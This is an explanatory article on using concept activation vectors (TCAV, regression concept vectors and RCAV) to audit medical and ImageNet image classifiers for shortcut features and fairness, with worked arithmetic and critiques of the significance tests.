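# Using concept-based explanations to audit neural networks for robustness and fairness

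## What a concept audit of an image classifier measures

A concept audit measures how much the output of a trained image classifier depends on a property that people can name, such as stripes, a ruler in the photograph or the sex of a patient. The auditor defines this property, called a concept, by collecting example images that show it. The best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), dates from 2017 and works without retraining the network. Many of its applications are medical, because a medical classifier can do well in testing for reasons that have little to do with disease.

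Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a purple ink, before surgery. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) measured how the ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink. On the clean photographs the network had a specificity of 84.1%, meaning it cleared 90 of the 107 benign moles. On the inked photographs of the same moles, specificity was 45.8%, or 49 of 107. Sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the network catches, rose from 95.7% to 100%, as one would expect if ink raises scores for moles and melanomas alike. The area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well the network ranks melanomas above moles, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so an auditor who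 looked at that figure alone would have missed most of the damage.

Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink appeared mostly on melanomas in the training images. If so, the ink was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data, though not for the intended reason, and that may fail on new data. When they cropped the ink out of the images, specificity rose to 97.2%, higher than on the unmarked photographs, which hints that other features around the lesion had also been lowering specificity.

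This is unusually strong evidence that the classifier relies on the ink, because the ink was the intended difference between the two photographs. Auditors can seldom run this kind of experiment. They can't, for example, X-ray the same chest with the patient's sex changed. A concept audit is a substitute that uses images the auditor already has and the numbers inside the network.

Auditors use concept audits to test robustness and fairness. A robustness audit tests whether the output depends on an artefact. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Concept Activation Vectors* gives the example of a chest X-ray model that ought to respond to tumour characteristics but might instead respond to the type of scanner or the position of the patient. A fairness audit tests whether the output depends on a protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, that should not improperly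 influence a decision. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and used it to find that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron" in a widely used image network. The calculation is the same for both purposes, but a positive finding means different things. Dependence on an artefact such as scanner type is a defect, whereas dependence on sex can be legitimate in medicine because some diseases are much more common in one sex. No score can determine whether that dependence is improper.

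### From an image to a logit

Most of the networks under audit are convolutional. They slide many small templates, called kernels, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the kernel by the kernel's weights and adds up the products. For example, if a row of pixels has brightness 10, 10, 200, 200 and the kernel is (−1, 1), the sums are 0, 190 and 0, and the 190 marks where dark turns to light. The grid of sums is called a feature map. The review *Prospects and challenges of deep learning in gynecologic malignancies* explains that feature maps can pick out edges, textures or more complex shapes. Another medical review, *The role of artificial intelligence in the management of liver diseases*, describes the remaining steps. An activation function such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, makes the network non-linear.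 Pooling shrinks the maps. Finally, the network flattens the maps into a single vector and passes it to fully connected layers, which classify the image.

An image's activation at a layer is the list of numbers that the layer produces for that image. A layer 14 cells wide and 14 high, with 256 feature maps, produces 14 × 14 × 256 = 50,176 numbers, so each image is a point in a 50,176-dimensional space. A logit is the network's raw score for a class. A further formula turns logits into probabilities. With two classes, a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2 means about 0.88.

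At a chosen layer, the network produces an activation *a*, from which the remaining layers compute a logit h(a). The gradient ∇h(a) has one entry for each entry of *a*, which gives the rate at which the logit changes as that entry of *a* increases and the others stay fixed.

An older kind of explanation, the heat map or saliency map, takes this gradient with respect to the pixels and colours each pixel by its influence. In the ink study, heat maps did point to the markings, because ink occupies a distinct area of the picture. But *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) notes that even a faithful saliency map shows "where" the model focused and not "what" it focused on. A bright patch over a mole could mean that the model relies on the mole's colour, its border or the contrast of the photograph, which has no specific location.

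People also often misread these maps. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption at the bottom, which was sometimes correct and sometimes random. They then showed heat maps to 50 online workers, who rated how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The test covered only two kinds of heat map, so the result may not apply to other visual explanations.

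### Building the TCAV score

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a network's "zebra" logit depends on stripes. The auditor gathers a set of photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The sets can be small, and Kim and colleagues got sensible results for one class with 30 search-engine pictures per concept. The auditor runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the activation space. The vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV), *v*. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) compares several variants of this method, including a simpler one that subtracts the average activation of the random images from that of the concept images.

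Now the zebras come in. For each zebra image the auditor computes the gradient of the zebra logit and takes its dot product with the CAV:

S = ∇h(a) · v

An image's concept sensitivity, S, is the directional derivative of the logit along *v*, which is the rate at which the logit changes when the activation moves a very small step in that direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.

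Suppose a toy network has two numbers per activation and the class has four images. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

| Image | Gradient | Gradient · v | Concept sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 + 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | 0 − 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −0.6 + 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

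The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their magnitudes. If the gradient of image 2 were (0, −2.5), its sensitivity would be −2 and the average over the four images would fall from 0.1 to −0.2. A step towards the concept would then lower the logit on average, but the score would still be 0.75. Two strongly positive sensitivities and two strongly negative ones would give 0.5, the same as a concept with no consistent effect. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could keep the magnitudes, but they chose the share of positives because it is easy to interpret across a whole class.

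Any two sets of images, even two random ones, yield a vector and therefore a score. The vector also depends on which random images the auditor drew and on chance in the training of the linear classifier. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They then use a t-test, which compares a difference between averages with the scatter in the data, to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

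Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the concept's scores with those of random vectors, which they build by training the classifier on one random set against another. The random vectors' scores form a null distribution, which shows the scores to expect when there is no real effect. They use 30 vectors per concept and Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances, and they call a concept meaningful only when p is below 0.01. The average random score is often close to 0.5, in which case this test is much the same as comparing the concept's scores with 0.5. When the average is not close to 0.5, the comparison with random vectors is safer.

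### When the score can only be 0 or 1

In the toy example each image had its own gradient. That happens only if something non-linear lies between the chosen layer and the logit. Suppose a single linear step remains:

h(a) = u · a + b

The gradient of this function is *u* for every image, so the concept sensitivity u · v is the same for every image in the class. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if u · v is positive and 0 if it is zero or negative. With u = (2, −1) and the CAV from the table, u · v = 0.4 and the score is 1. Turning the CAV slightly, to about (0.4, 0.917), changes u · v to −0.117. The score drops to 0, although the network is the same and the sensitivity has changed by only about 0.52.

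This is common. In ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, two standard networks, only average pooling and a linear layer follow the last block, and averaging is also linear. Nicolson and colleagues exclude layers like this last block from their analysis for this reason. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran the TCAV routine of Captum, an open-source explanation library, with its default settings. Of the resulting scores, 95.8% were exactly 0 or 1.

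Averaging scores over runs hides whether the variation is between images or between vectors. If 24 of 30 runs score 1 and 6 score 0, the mean of 0.8 is the fraction of vectors that scored 1, though it looks like a fraction of the images.

According to *α-TCAV* (2026), the variance of the usual CAVs is inversely proportional to the number of random images, under mild assumptions, but the variance of the TCAV scores does not necessarily shrink as more images are added. In the linear case, for example, if the CAVs settle around a direction almost at right angles to *u*, a small change in a CAV is enough to flip the sign of its dot product with *u*.

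### Chance findings, and how to test the audit itself

A concept audit can report that a model relies on a concept when it does not (a false positive) or miss a concept that the model does rely on (a false negative). In a safety audit, a false negative leaves a fault in place. False positives are also harmful, because they lead engineers to look for faults that do not exist and, in a fairness audit, amount to an unfounded accusation.

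The usual guard against false positives is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is nothing to find. Auditors who report everything with p below 0.05 accept a 5% chance of a false positive each time they test an irrelevant concept. Testing twenty concepts at five layers takes 100 tests, so if none of the concepts matters, the auditor should expect about five false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. Tests at neighbouring layers are not independent, which leaves the expected number unchanged but makes the false positives cluster. An irrelevant concept may therefore be significant at three layers in a row and look well confirmed.

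The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 100 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, which keeps the probability of one or more false positives at or below 5%, however the tests depend on each other. The correction also increases false negatives. Kim and colleagues apply it with a divisor of 2, which is far too small for an audit that scores many concepts at many layers.

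A less strict aim is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the concepts that an audit reports. At a rate of 5%, an audit with 40 findings contains about two false ones on average. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with k × 0.05 / 100 (for 100 tests), and reports every concept up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. The limit for the twelfth smallest p-value is 0.006, for example, while the Bonferroni limit is 0.0005 for every test. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds only under some conditions on how the tests depend on one another.

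All such corrections assume that the p-values are valid, which is a weak assumption for TCAV because enough repeated runs can make a trivial departure from 0.5 significant. Suppose the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. After 30 runs, the t statistic against 0.5 is about 0.8, which is not significant. After 500 runs, it is about 3.4, and p is below 0.001. The auditor learns nothing new about the network or the concept from the extra runs, because each one reuses the same concept and class images. One alternative is a permutation test, which shuffles the concept labels to see what scores arise by chance.

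Auditors can also test the audit on cases with a known answer. A positive control is a model or concept for which the audit should report reliance, and a negative control is one for which it should not. Kim and colleagues used the captioned zebras, cabs and cucumbers as a positive control. They estimated what each network relied on by testing it on pictures without captions. If it remained accurate, it had been using the picture. TCAV scores closely matched that benchmark, including for cucumbers, where the networks' use of the caption changed with how reliable the words were. The result is encouraging, but the problem was easy because it had three classes and a planted signal with no natural link to the objects.

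In an audit that used generated images instead of TCAV, Rahman and colleagues trained classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels as a negative control, so the images could predict the labels only by chance. Some of these classifiers still gave statistically significant responses, so significance alone did not separate real reliance from noise.

Controls can fail because of confounding, in which a property correlated with the one under study produces the effect attributed to it. Rahman and colleagues built one positive control for blue-whitish veil, a hazy bluish film over a lesion. The two groups of training images differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil and by 1.22 in visible blood vessels. A network trained on that contrast can learn to detect the vessels, and an audit that correctly identifies vessels then fails the test. Concept images can also be confounded. If every photograph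 with a ruler comes from one clinic with dim lighting, the "ruler" vector partly represents dim lighting.

### Encoded and used

The first half of the TCAV procedure trains a linear classifier, known elsewhere as a linear probe, on a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations encode the concept, but not that the network's output depends on it. A chest X-ray network, for example, might encode a patient's sex because anatomy affects much of the image, even if its diagnosis does not depend on sex.

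The best demonstrations that a model can encode a property without using it come from language models, where probing has a longer history. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, from models trained on data in which that property could not help with the task. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that a model cannot use a property its representations lack, so being extractable is necessary for a property to be used, but not sufficient. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this point as well established.

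TCAV goes further than a probe because it uses the gradient of the output, but it takes that gradient along the direction *v* that the probe found. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* warns that the encoding a probe extracts need not be the one the model uses, and this applies to TCAV too. If *v* mixes the intended concept with another feature that the network uses, the score will be high because of that other feature rather than the concept.

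Nicolson and colleagues produced what looks like such a case with synthetic images of coloured shapes. In one version of the data, triangles came in several colours, but only triangles could be red. The concept "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on stripes and shape. It did not receive a high score in the version without the link between red and triangles. The network classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles correctly, so the researchers conclude that it probably does not use red and that the score is misleading, caused by the overlap between the "red" and "triangle" vectors. This is plausible but not certain. Red guarantees a triangle in that dataset, so a network could add a little to the logit for red and never make a mistake. Settling the question would require the ink study's method, which here means giving the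 network the same striped triangle in red and in blue and comparing the logits.

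## A diabetic retinopathy model compared with doctors' criteria

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (proliferative disease, in which abnormal new blood vessels grow). Kim and colleagues used this task as the medical test of TCAV in their original paper. They could not add a haemorrhage to a patient's eye to test the TCAV scores, so they compared the scores with the signs that doctors look for.

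The task and, it seems, the classifier come from *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017). Krause and colleagues trained ten Inception-v4 networks on more than 1.6 million photographs from 238,610 people and combined their predictions. On 1,813 photographs for which three retina specialists had agreed on a grade, the system did about as well as individual ophthalmologists.

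At level 4, the TCAV scores agreed with the doctors on the concepts listed in *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation* (2023). The diagnostic concepts scored high: laser scars, bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye, and new vessels with fibrous tissue. Venous beading (an irregular widening of the veins), which is not diagnostic at this level, scored low. This agreement does not rule out a shortcut. Laser scars come from a treatment for advanced disease, so a classifier that relies on them could do well on treated patients and miss the disease in untreated ones.

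At level 1, microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the smallest vessels, scored high, as they should. A concept more typical of level 2 also scored high. Kim and colleagues call it "aneurysms" and abbreviate it as HMA, which in retinal grading usually stands for haemorrhages and microaneurysms. The model often graded level 1 eyes as level 2, and the researchers took HMA's high score to be consistent with that error. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less weight at level 1. Kim and colleagues concluded that TCAV may help experts interpret and fix model errors, but they report no attempt to make this fix.

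A later review, *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, describes the test as a success in detecting "microaneurysms and aneurysms". It does not mention that the aneurysm score was the one that conflicted with the doctors' criteria.

### A wrong model or a wrong explanation

The network may treat haemorrhages as a sign of mild disease, or the concept vector may be inaccurate. Eyes with haemorrhages usually have microaneurysms too, so the HMA vector may point partly towards microaneurysms, which ought to raise the level 1 logit. Kim and colleagues tried to limit such overlap with relative CAVs, which they get by training the linear classifier to separate one concept's images from images of related concepts instead of random ones. This works only if the people who label the images can tell the concepts apart, which is hard here. Krause and colleagues examined 193 photographs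 on which the majority grade of three ophthalmologists differed from the specialists' agreed grade. In 30 of them, the grades differed because the graders disagreed over whether a spot was a haemorrhage or a microaneurysm.

The model's errors may partly reflect its grading thresholds, which makes them weaker evidence about the network itself than they seem. In the test set of Krause and colleagues, the system graded 74 of the 125 mild cases as moderate and only 43 as mild. The researchers attribute the over-grading to running the system at very high sensitivity. The system checks for proliferative disease first, then severe, then moderate, and assigns the first grade whose probability exceeds a threshold. An eye can therefore be graded moderate even when the network gives mild a higher probability. TCAV cannot detect this, because the thresholds apply after the network has computed its logits.

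The high HMA score means that a step towards HMA raises the logit for *mild* (level 1), but the error to be explained is that the model grades too many images as *moderate* (level 2). HMA can explain this error only if the same step raises the level 2 logit by more. If the step raises the level 1 logit by 0.2 and the level 2 logit by 0.5, TCAV counts the image as positive for level 1, although the balance shifts by 0.3 towards moderate. If the level 2 logit rises by only 0.1, TCAV still counts the image as positive for level 1, but the balance shifts towards mild. In both cases, following the doctor's request literally would make the over-grading worse, because it would remove the 0.2 that favours mild. An auditor who wants to explain this error should measure the sensitivity of the difference between the two logits.

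In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) ran a similar audit on another network, DenseNet-121. For each of six retinal signs, they used 45 images that showed the sign and 45 that did not, and repeated the test with 20 different sets of images without the sign. They also balanced the other signs between the two groups, which should reduce the overlap problem. The scores mostly matched the clinical criteria, with microaneurysms highest at level 1 and new vessels highest at level 4. At level 2, however, abnormal small vessels within the retina scored highest, although doctors associate them mainly with level 3. The researchers checked the data, found that several level 2 images did contain these vessels, and judged the model's reliance on them reasonable.

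They may be right. But Kim and colleagues attributed their mismatch to a fault in the model, Storås and Sundgaard attributed theirs to the contents of the dataset, and both studies counted matches as encouraging. If mismatches are explained this way, it is hard to see what result would have counted against TCAV. Agreement still makes it more plausible that the network uses medically sensible features, since arbitrary scores would seldom put the right signs at the right levels. It does not establish this, because a faulty vector can also produce the expected answer. If many eyes with new vessels also have laser scars, the "new vessels" vector may partly represent scars and score high at level 4 even if the network does not use the vessels. To tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong, an auditor needs a case in which the features the model relies on are known independently of TCAV.

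### Captions as an approximate known answer

Kim and colleagues tried to build such a case with the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on versions of the dataset that differed only in how reliable the captions were. At a noise level of 0, every caption named the object. At 0.3, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random word such as "rabbit". They made an image vector from each class's pictures and a caption vector from captioned pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

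Judged by their accuracy without captions, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs at every noise level, even when the caption was always correct and would have been enough on its own. The TCAV score for the image concept was high, consistent with this result. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the image score rose as the captions became noisier.

This is better evidence for TCAV than the retinopathy case because the benchmark does not depend on what anyone expects the network to do. The benchmark is still approximate, because good accuracy without a caption shows only that the picture was sufficient, and a network that used both the picture and the caption might also pass. The comparison also covers only four networks, and the researchers judged the match by its overall pattern.

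The researchers used the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise for the heat-map study, in which online workers did barely better than guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the workers' ratings either did not differ significantly between picture and caption or favoured the wrong one. Whenever one of the two types of map led to the right answer, the other did not. The workers did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would have understood those better.

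### Race and gender in ImageNet classifiers

Kim and colleagues also audited GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two networks that classify everyday objects. Researchers commonly train them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The audit tested concepts of colour, texture, objects, gender and race, none of which was among the networks' class labels. Many results were unsurprising, such as the importance of red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. "Arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts tested, which fits an earlier finding that images generated to show what a network had learned about dumbbells included an arm holding the dumbbell.

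Besides linking "female" with "apron", the audit linked a particular race with "ping-pong ball". The race concepts were Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian, and the signal became stronger towards the final layer. An earlier study had already noticed the ping-pong association by looking at images, and TCAV quantified it.

These scores were relative. Suppose the auditor trains the "female" vector on pictures of women against pictures of men. The "male" vector is then the same vector reversed, so every image with a positive sensitivity to one has a negative sensitivity to the other. Setting aside sensitivities of exactly zero, a score of 0.9 for "female" implies 0.1 for "male", so the second score adds no information.

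The vectors also reflect whatever tends to appear with a concept in its example images. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs. A "female" vector may likewise include hairstyles, clothing or kitchens. The apron result shows that the logit rises along a direction that separates the two sets of pictures, but not which differences between the sets the network uses.

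A high "female" score is a good reason to measure the network's error rates, but it does not show that the network treats anyone unfairly. To show that, an auditor would have to compare outcomes, such as how often the network misses an apron on a man and on a woman. These error rates could be equal despite a high score, or could differ without one, for example because the photographs of one group are of poorer quality.

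### Breast-cancer features chosen by pathologists

Researchers soon applied the method to cancer. In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the status of three proteins that guide treatment: the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2. Laboratories normally test for each protein with a special stain, but the networks used small square patches cut from routine tissue images.

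Breast pathologists helped choose six concepts with known or likely links to these proteins: high-grade carcinoma, low-grade carcinoma, invasive lobular carcinoma, ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer still confined to the milk ducts), fibrous changes in the tissue next to the tumour, and immune cells within the tumour. The researchers sampled at least 100 patches for each concept, 500 for each biomarker class, and ten sets of 500 random patches. They trained 20 linear classifiers per concept.

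Most of the results matched established pathology. For the oestrogen receptor, the low-grade concept was associated with positive predictions and immune cells with negative ones. For the progesterone receptor, low-grade and lobular cancer were associated with positive predictions and high-grade cancer with negative ones. Pathologists who reviewed heat maps also identified low-grade tumour and lobular-looking rows of cells as influential for positive predictions of both receptors, which lends the results some support.

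The pathologists chose concepts they already expected to matter, so this audit could confirm that the networks used sensible features but could not reveal a reliance on something like a scanner or a staining batch. In a different analysis, the researchers grouped patches by visual similarity and found the clearest conflict with known pathology. The networks mostly classified patches from mucinous (mucus-producing) tumours as negative for both hormone receptors, although such tumours are mostly positive. Gamble and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few of them.

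The scores also don't measure how good a model is. For whole slides, the area under the ROC curve was 0.86 for the oestrogen receptor but only 0.60 for HER2 (chance is 0.5), yet the HER2 scores also formed a medically plausible pattern. The choice of layer raises another doubt. The researchers took activations just before the fully connected part of an Inception-v3 network. In the standard version, only averaging and a linear layer separate that point from the logits. If their network had the same structure there and they differentiated the logit, each vector could score only 0 or 1.

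### From presence to measurement

Many medical concepts are matters of degree. Every cell nucleus has a size, so "large nuclei" is an awkward thing to define with one set of images that have it and another that don't. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced the linear classifier with a linear regression. They measured the nuclei in 300 patches of breast tissue and looked for the vector *v* that best predicts the measurement *c* from the activation *a*:

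c(x) ≈ v · a(x)

This regression concept vector points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. The concept sensitivity is again the gradient of the output multiplied by the vector. To summarise the sensitivities, the researchers proposed a bidirectional relevance score, Br:

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

R² is the share of the variation in the measurement that the regression explains. With an R² of 0.5, a mean sensitivity of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, Br is 0.25. If R² were 0.05, Br would be 0.025, so a vector that barely represents its concept gets a low score. The researchers then divide all the scores by the largest absolute value, which puts them between −1 and 1. This makes the scores easy to compare, but the top concept always gets 1 or −1, even if no concept matters much.

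They applied the method to a ResNet-101 network that detects tumour tissue in lymph nodes. The texture measure "contrast" raised the tumour output, with a Br of 0.25 and a TCAV score of 0.75. Another texture measure, "correlation", strongly lowered it, with a Br of −1 and a TCAV score of 0.1. The weighting by R² was useful for the Euler number, which counts objects minus holes. The regression barely captured this measure, and its vectors looked like random directions. The Euler number still passed the significance test for TCAV, with a p-value of 0.01, but with Br the p-value was 1.0. The TCAV result was an early sign of a weakness that later work examined directly.

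Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, improved the regression by reducing each feature map to one number before fitting. Flattened maps can contain millions of numbers, far too many to fit reliably with 300 patches. When they kept only each map's maximum, R² for nucleus area in the deepest layer they tested rose from 0.46 to 0.60. They also extended Br to several classes, to measure how a concept affects every class's logit on images of every class. On handwritten digits, they found that a stretched 3 is more likely to be misread as a 9, a 7 or a 5. The same calculation on the retinopathy model would have shown how HMA affects the "moderate" logit in mild cases.

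The two scores gave opposite directions for the effect of nucleus area. The TCAV score was 0.34, so larger nuclei raised the tumour output for only about a third of the images. Br was 0.10, so the average effect was positive. Both can be true. For example, if 34 of 100 images have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other 66 have −0.2, the average is 0.038. Pathologists assign higher grades to tumours with larger nuclei, so a positive effect would seem more natural to them. But an auditor who prefers Br for that reason assumes that the network follows the pathologists' rule, which the audit was meant to test.

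## A lymph-node classifier with a contrast bias, and the false positives of the significance test

In the lymph-node study by Graziani and colleagues, the Euler number passed TCAV's significance test although the regression barely captured it. Pfau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found the same fault when they tried TCAV on two ordinary concepts that should not have mattered to the classes. Both concepts passed the test every time. Their alternative, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), keeps the concept vector but replaces the score and the significance test. They also built two sets of images with a planted bias to check the scores against a known answer.

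### A step of fixed length

RCAV trains the concept vector *v* in the usual way and scales it to length 1. Instead of taking a gradient, it adds α times the vector to an image's activation *a*, runs the rest of the network, and compares the class probability p before and after. The difference is the image-level score:

s(x) = p(a + αv) − p(a)

The published code, in the GitHub repository for Keiser Lab's *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, uses a step size α of 10 by default. To score a whole dataset, RCAV takes the share of images whose probability does not fall and subtracts 0.5:

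S = (share of images with s(x) ≥ 0) − 0.5

If the probability rises or stays the same for 80 of 100 images, S is 0.3. The score runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means the step has no consistent effect.

A gradient describes the network only very close to an activation. Suppose that the logit along the concept vector is 2 × max(0, t − 3), where t is the activation's position along the vector. For an image at t = 1, both the logit and the gradient are 0, so TCAV does not count the image as positive. Moving the activation 4 units along the vector, to t = 5, raises the logit to 4 and, with two classes, the probability from 0.5 to 0.98. ReLUs can create flat stretches like this one anywhere in a network. The gradient can also be positive even though a larger step towards the concept would lower the logit.

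The auditor now has to choose a step size. A very short step has the same flaw as the gradient, and a very long one can move the activation outside the region that real images reach, where the output is a poor guide to how the network treats them. A longer step also doesn't help in a two-class network if only linear operations remain before the logits, because the logits then shift by the same amount for every image. S can therefore only be −0.5 or 0.5, just as the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1.

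### Lymph-node images with a planted contrast bias

For their first benchmark, Pfau and colleagues used CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides for detecting the spread of breast cancer. They raised the contrast of the tumour images so that a network would learn contrast as a shortcut during training. Contrast is also easy to adjust in a test image, so they changed it by 3% and recorded the shift in predicted probability as a reference value for each image. The ink study similarly compared two pictures of the same tissue with one intended difference.

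They then checked whether each method ranks images in the right order. For a pair of images, the method is right if it gives the higher score to the image whose prediction depends more on contrast. RCAV ordered 92% of pairs correctly and TCAV 45%, where guessing would give 50%. (The TCAV figure uses the concept sensitivity of each image, since the TCAV score itself is a single number for a whole class.)

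Pfau and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, the share of correctly ordered pairs minus the share of wrongly ordered ones. It was 0.85 for RCAV and −0.09 for TCAV. RCAV ordered 92% of pairs correctly and 8% wrongly, which gives a tau of 0.84 and matches the reported value apart from rounding. Tau therefore adds no evidence beyond the percentage of correctly ordered pairs.

TCAV's result depends heavily on the layer. At deeper layers it ordered 68% to 70% of pairs correctly, well above chance, so an auditor who saw only the 45% result would be wrong to conclude that the concept sensitivities contain no information about contrast.

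With a step size of 0.1, a hundredth of the default, RCAV still had an area under the ROC curve (another measure of ranking) of 0.93. A step that short should behave much like a gradient. If it works nearly as well as a long one, the network's flat stretches and bends probably explain little of RCAV's advantage on this benchmark.

A more likely explanation is that RCAV measures probabilities and TCAV measures logits, while the reference values are changes in probability. With two classes, a small change in the logit changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much, where p is the starting probability. Suppose a step towards higher contrast raises one image's logit by 0.2 and another's by 0.5. If the first image starts at a probability of 0.5 and the second at 0.98, their probabilities rise by 0.05 and about 0.01. The second image therefore has the larger change in logit but the smaller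 change in probability, so only a ranking by probability matches the reference values.

This also makes 50% too low a threshold for RCAV. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for images whose predicted tumour probability is near 0.5, so their probabilities change most whatever the concept. A vector almost unrelated to contrast could therefore order many pairs correctly if it raised the tumour logit by a similar amount for every image. The fair comparison is with vectors trained on shuffled concept labels. Keiser Lab's code counts how many of these achieve a tau at least as high as the real vector's.

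The code also ranks images for TCAV in a surprising way, by the cosine *distance* between the gradient and the concept vector, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This distance shrinks as the gradient turns towards the concept, so a perfect ranking would come out reversed. The distance also does not depend on the gradient's length. Gradients of (1, 0) and (10, 0) have the same cosine distance from any vector, although the second implies ten times the sensitivity.

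If the researchers used this function for the lymph-node figures, TCAV's 45% should be 55%, and its 68% to 70% at deeper layers should be 30% to 32%. The deeper-layer results would then be oddly bad, which is some reason to think they used a different function. The repository can't confirm this because it contains the clothing experiment but not the lymph-node one. Either way, the benchmark is better evidence for RCAV's ranking of images than for the exact size of its lead over TCAV.

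### Textured clothing

The second benchmark starts from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. The code fills the outline of each garment with a texture. T-shirts get zigzags, shirts get spirals, and the other eight classes get dots or stripes. T-shirts and shirts have similar outlines, so training strongly favours telling them apart by texture.

The concept vector comes from 250 garments with spirals and 250 with zigzags, drawn from all ten classes so that the vector does not just represent shirts. For the reference values, the code takes a T-shirt, blends 10% of a spiral into its zigzag texture, and records the change in the probability of "shirt". RCAV then has to predict which T-shirts the blending affects most.

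RCAV ordered 64% of the pairs correctly and TCAV 53%, which correspond to tau values of about 0.28 and 0.06. RCAV did much worse than it had on contrast, though still better than guessing. An auditor could use its ranking to say something about T-shirts in general, but should be wary of using it to explain how one particular T-shirt was classified.

Pfau and colleagues explain the drop with a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors. A single concept vector works well only if adding the concept moves every image's activation in roughly the same direction, which doesn't seem to happen with textures. Suppose one spiral pattern moves activations along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). Their average direction, scaled to length 1, is about (0.71, 0.71), and a single vector in that direction captures at most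 half of the squared length of either movement, whatever the step size.

This limits RCAV in medical audits too. Contrast is a single adjustment to the whole image, so it is a nearly ideal concept for a method based on one direction. But many clinical signs vary in shape, size and position, and are probably more like the textures.

### Shuffling the concept labels

The other half of RCAV is its significance test, a permutation test. It estimates how large a score can be when the concept labels are meaningless:

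1. Train a vector on the concept images and the comparison images, and compute its score S.
2. Pool the two groups, shuffle the labels, train a new vector on the shuffled groups, and compute its score.
3. Repeat the second step many times (500 by default) to build a null distribution.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled scores that are at least as far from 0 as S.

If the real score is 0.3 and 40 of the 500 shuffled scores are at 0.3 or beyond in either direction, the p-value is 40/500 = 0.08.

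Kim and colleagues' t-test compares the average score with 0.5, but all the vectors being averaged use the same concept images, so they tend to point in similar directions and get similar scores. The spread of their scores reflects how much the vector changes when the auditor draws new random images. It does not measure how widely the scores of meaningless vectors vary around 0.5, and that variation can be much larger.

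Suppose an irrelevant concept gets an average TCAV score of 0.62 over 500 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error is 0.03/√500, or about 0.0013, so the t statistic against 0.5 is about 89 and the concept looks overwhelmingly significant. But if the scores of vectors trained on shuffled labels average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the concept's score is only 0.6 standard deviations above their mean, and many of these meaningless vectors would score higher. Pfau and colleagues criticise the t-test for underestimating the variance of the null distribution in this way.

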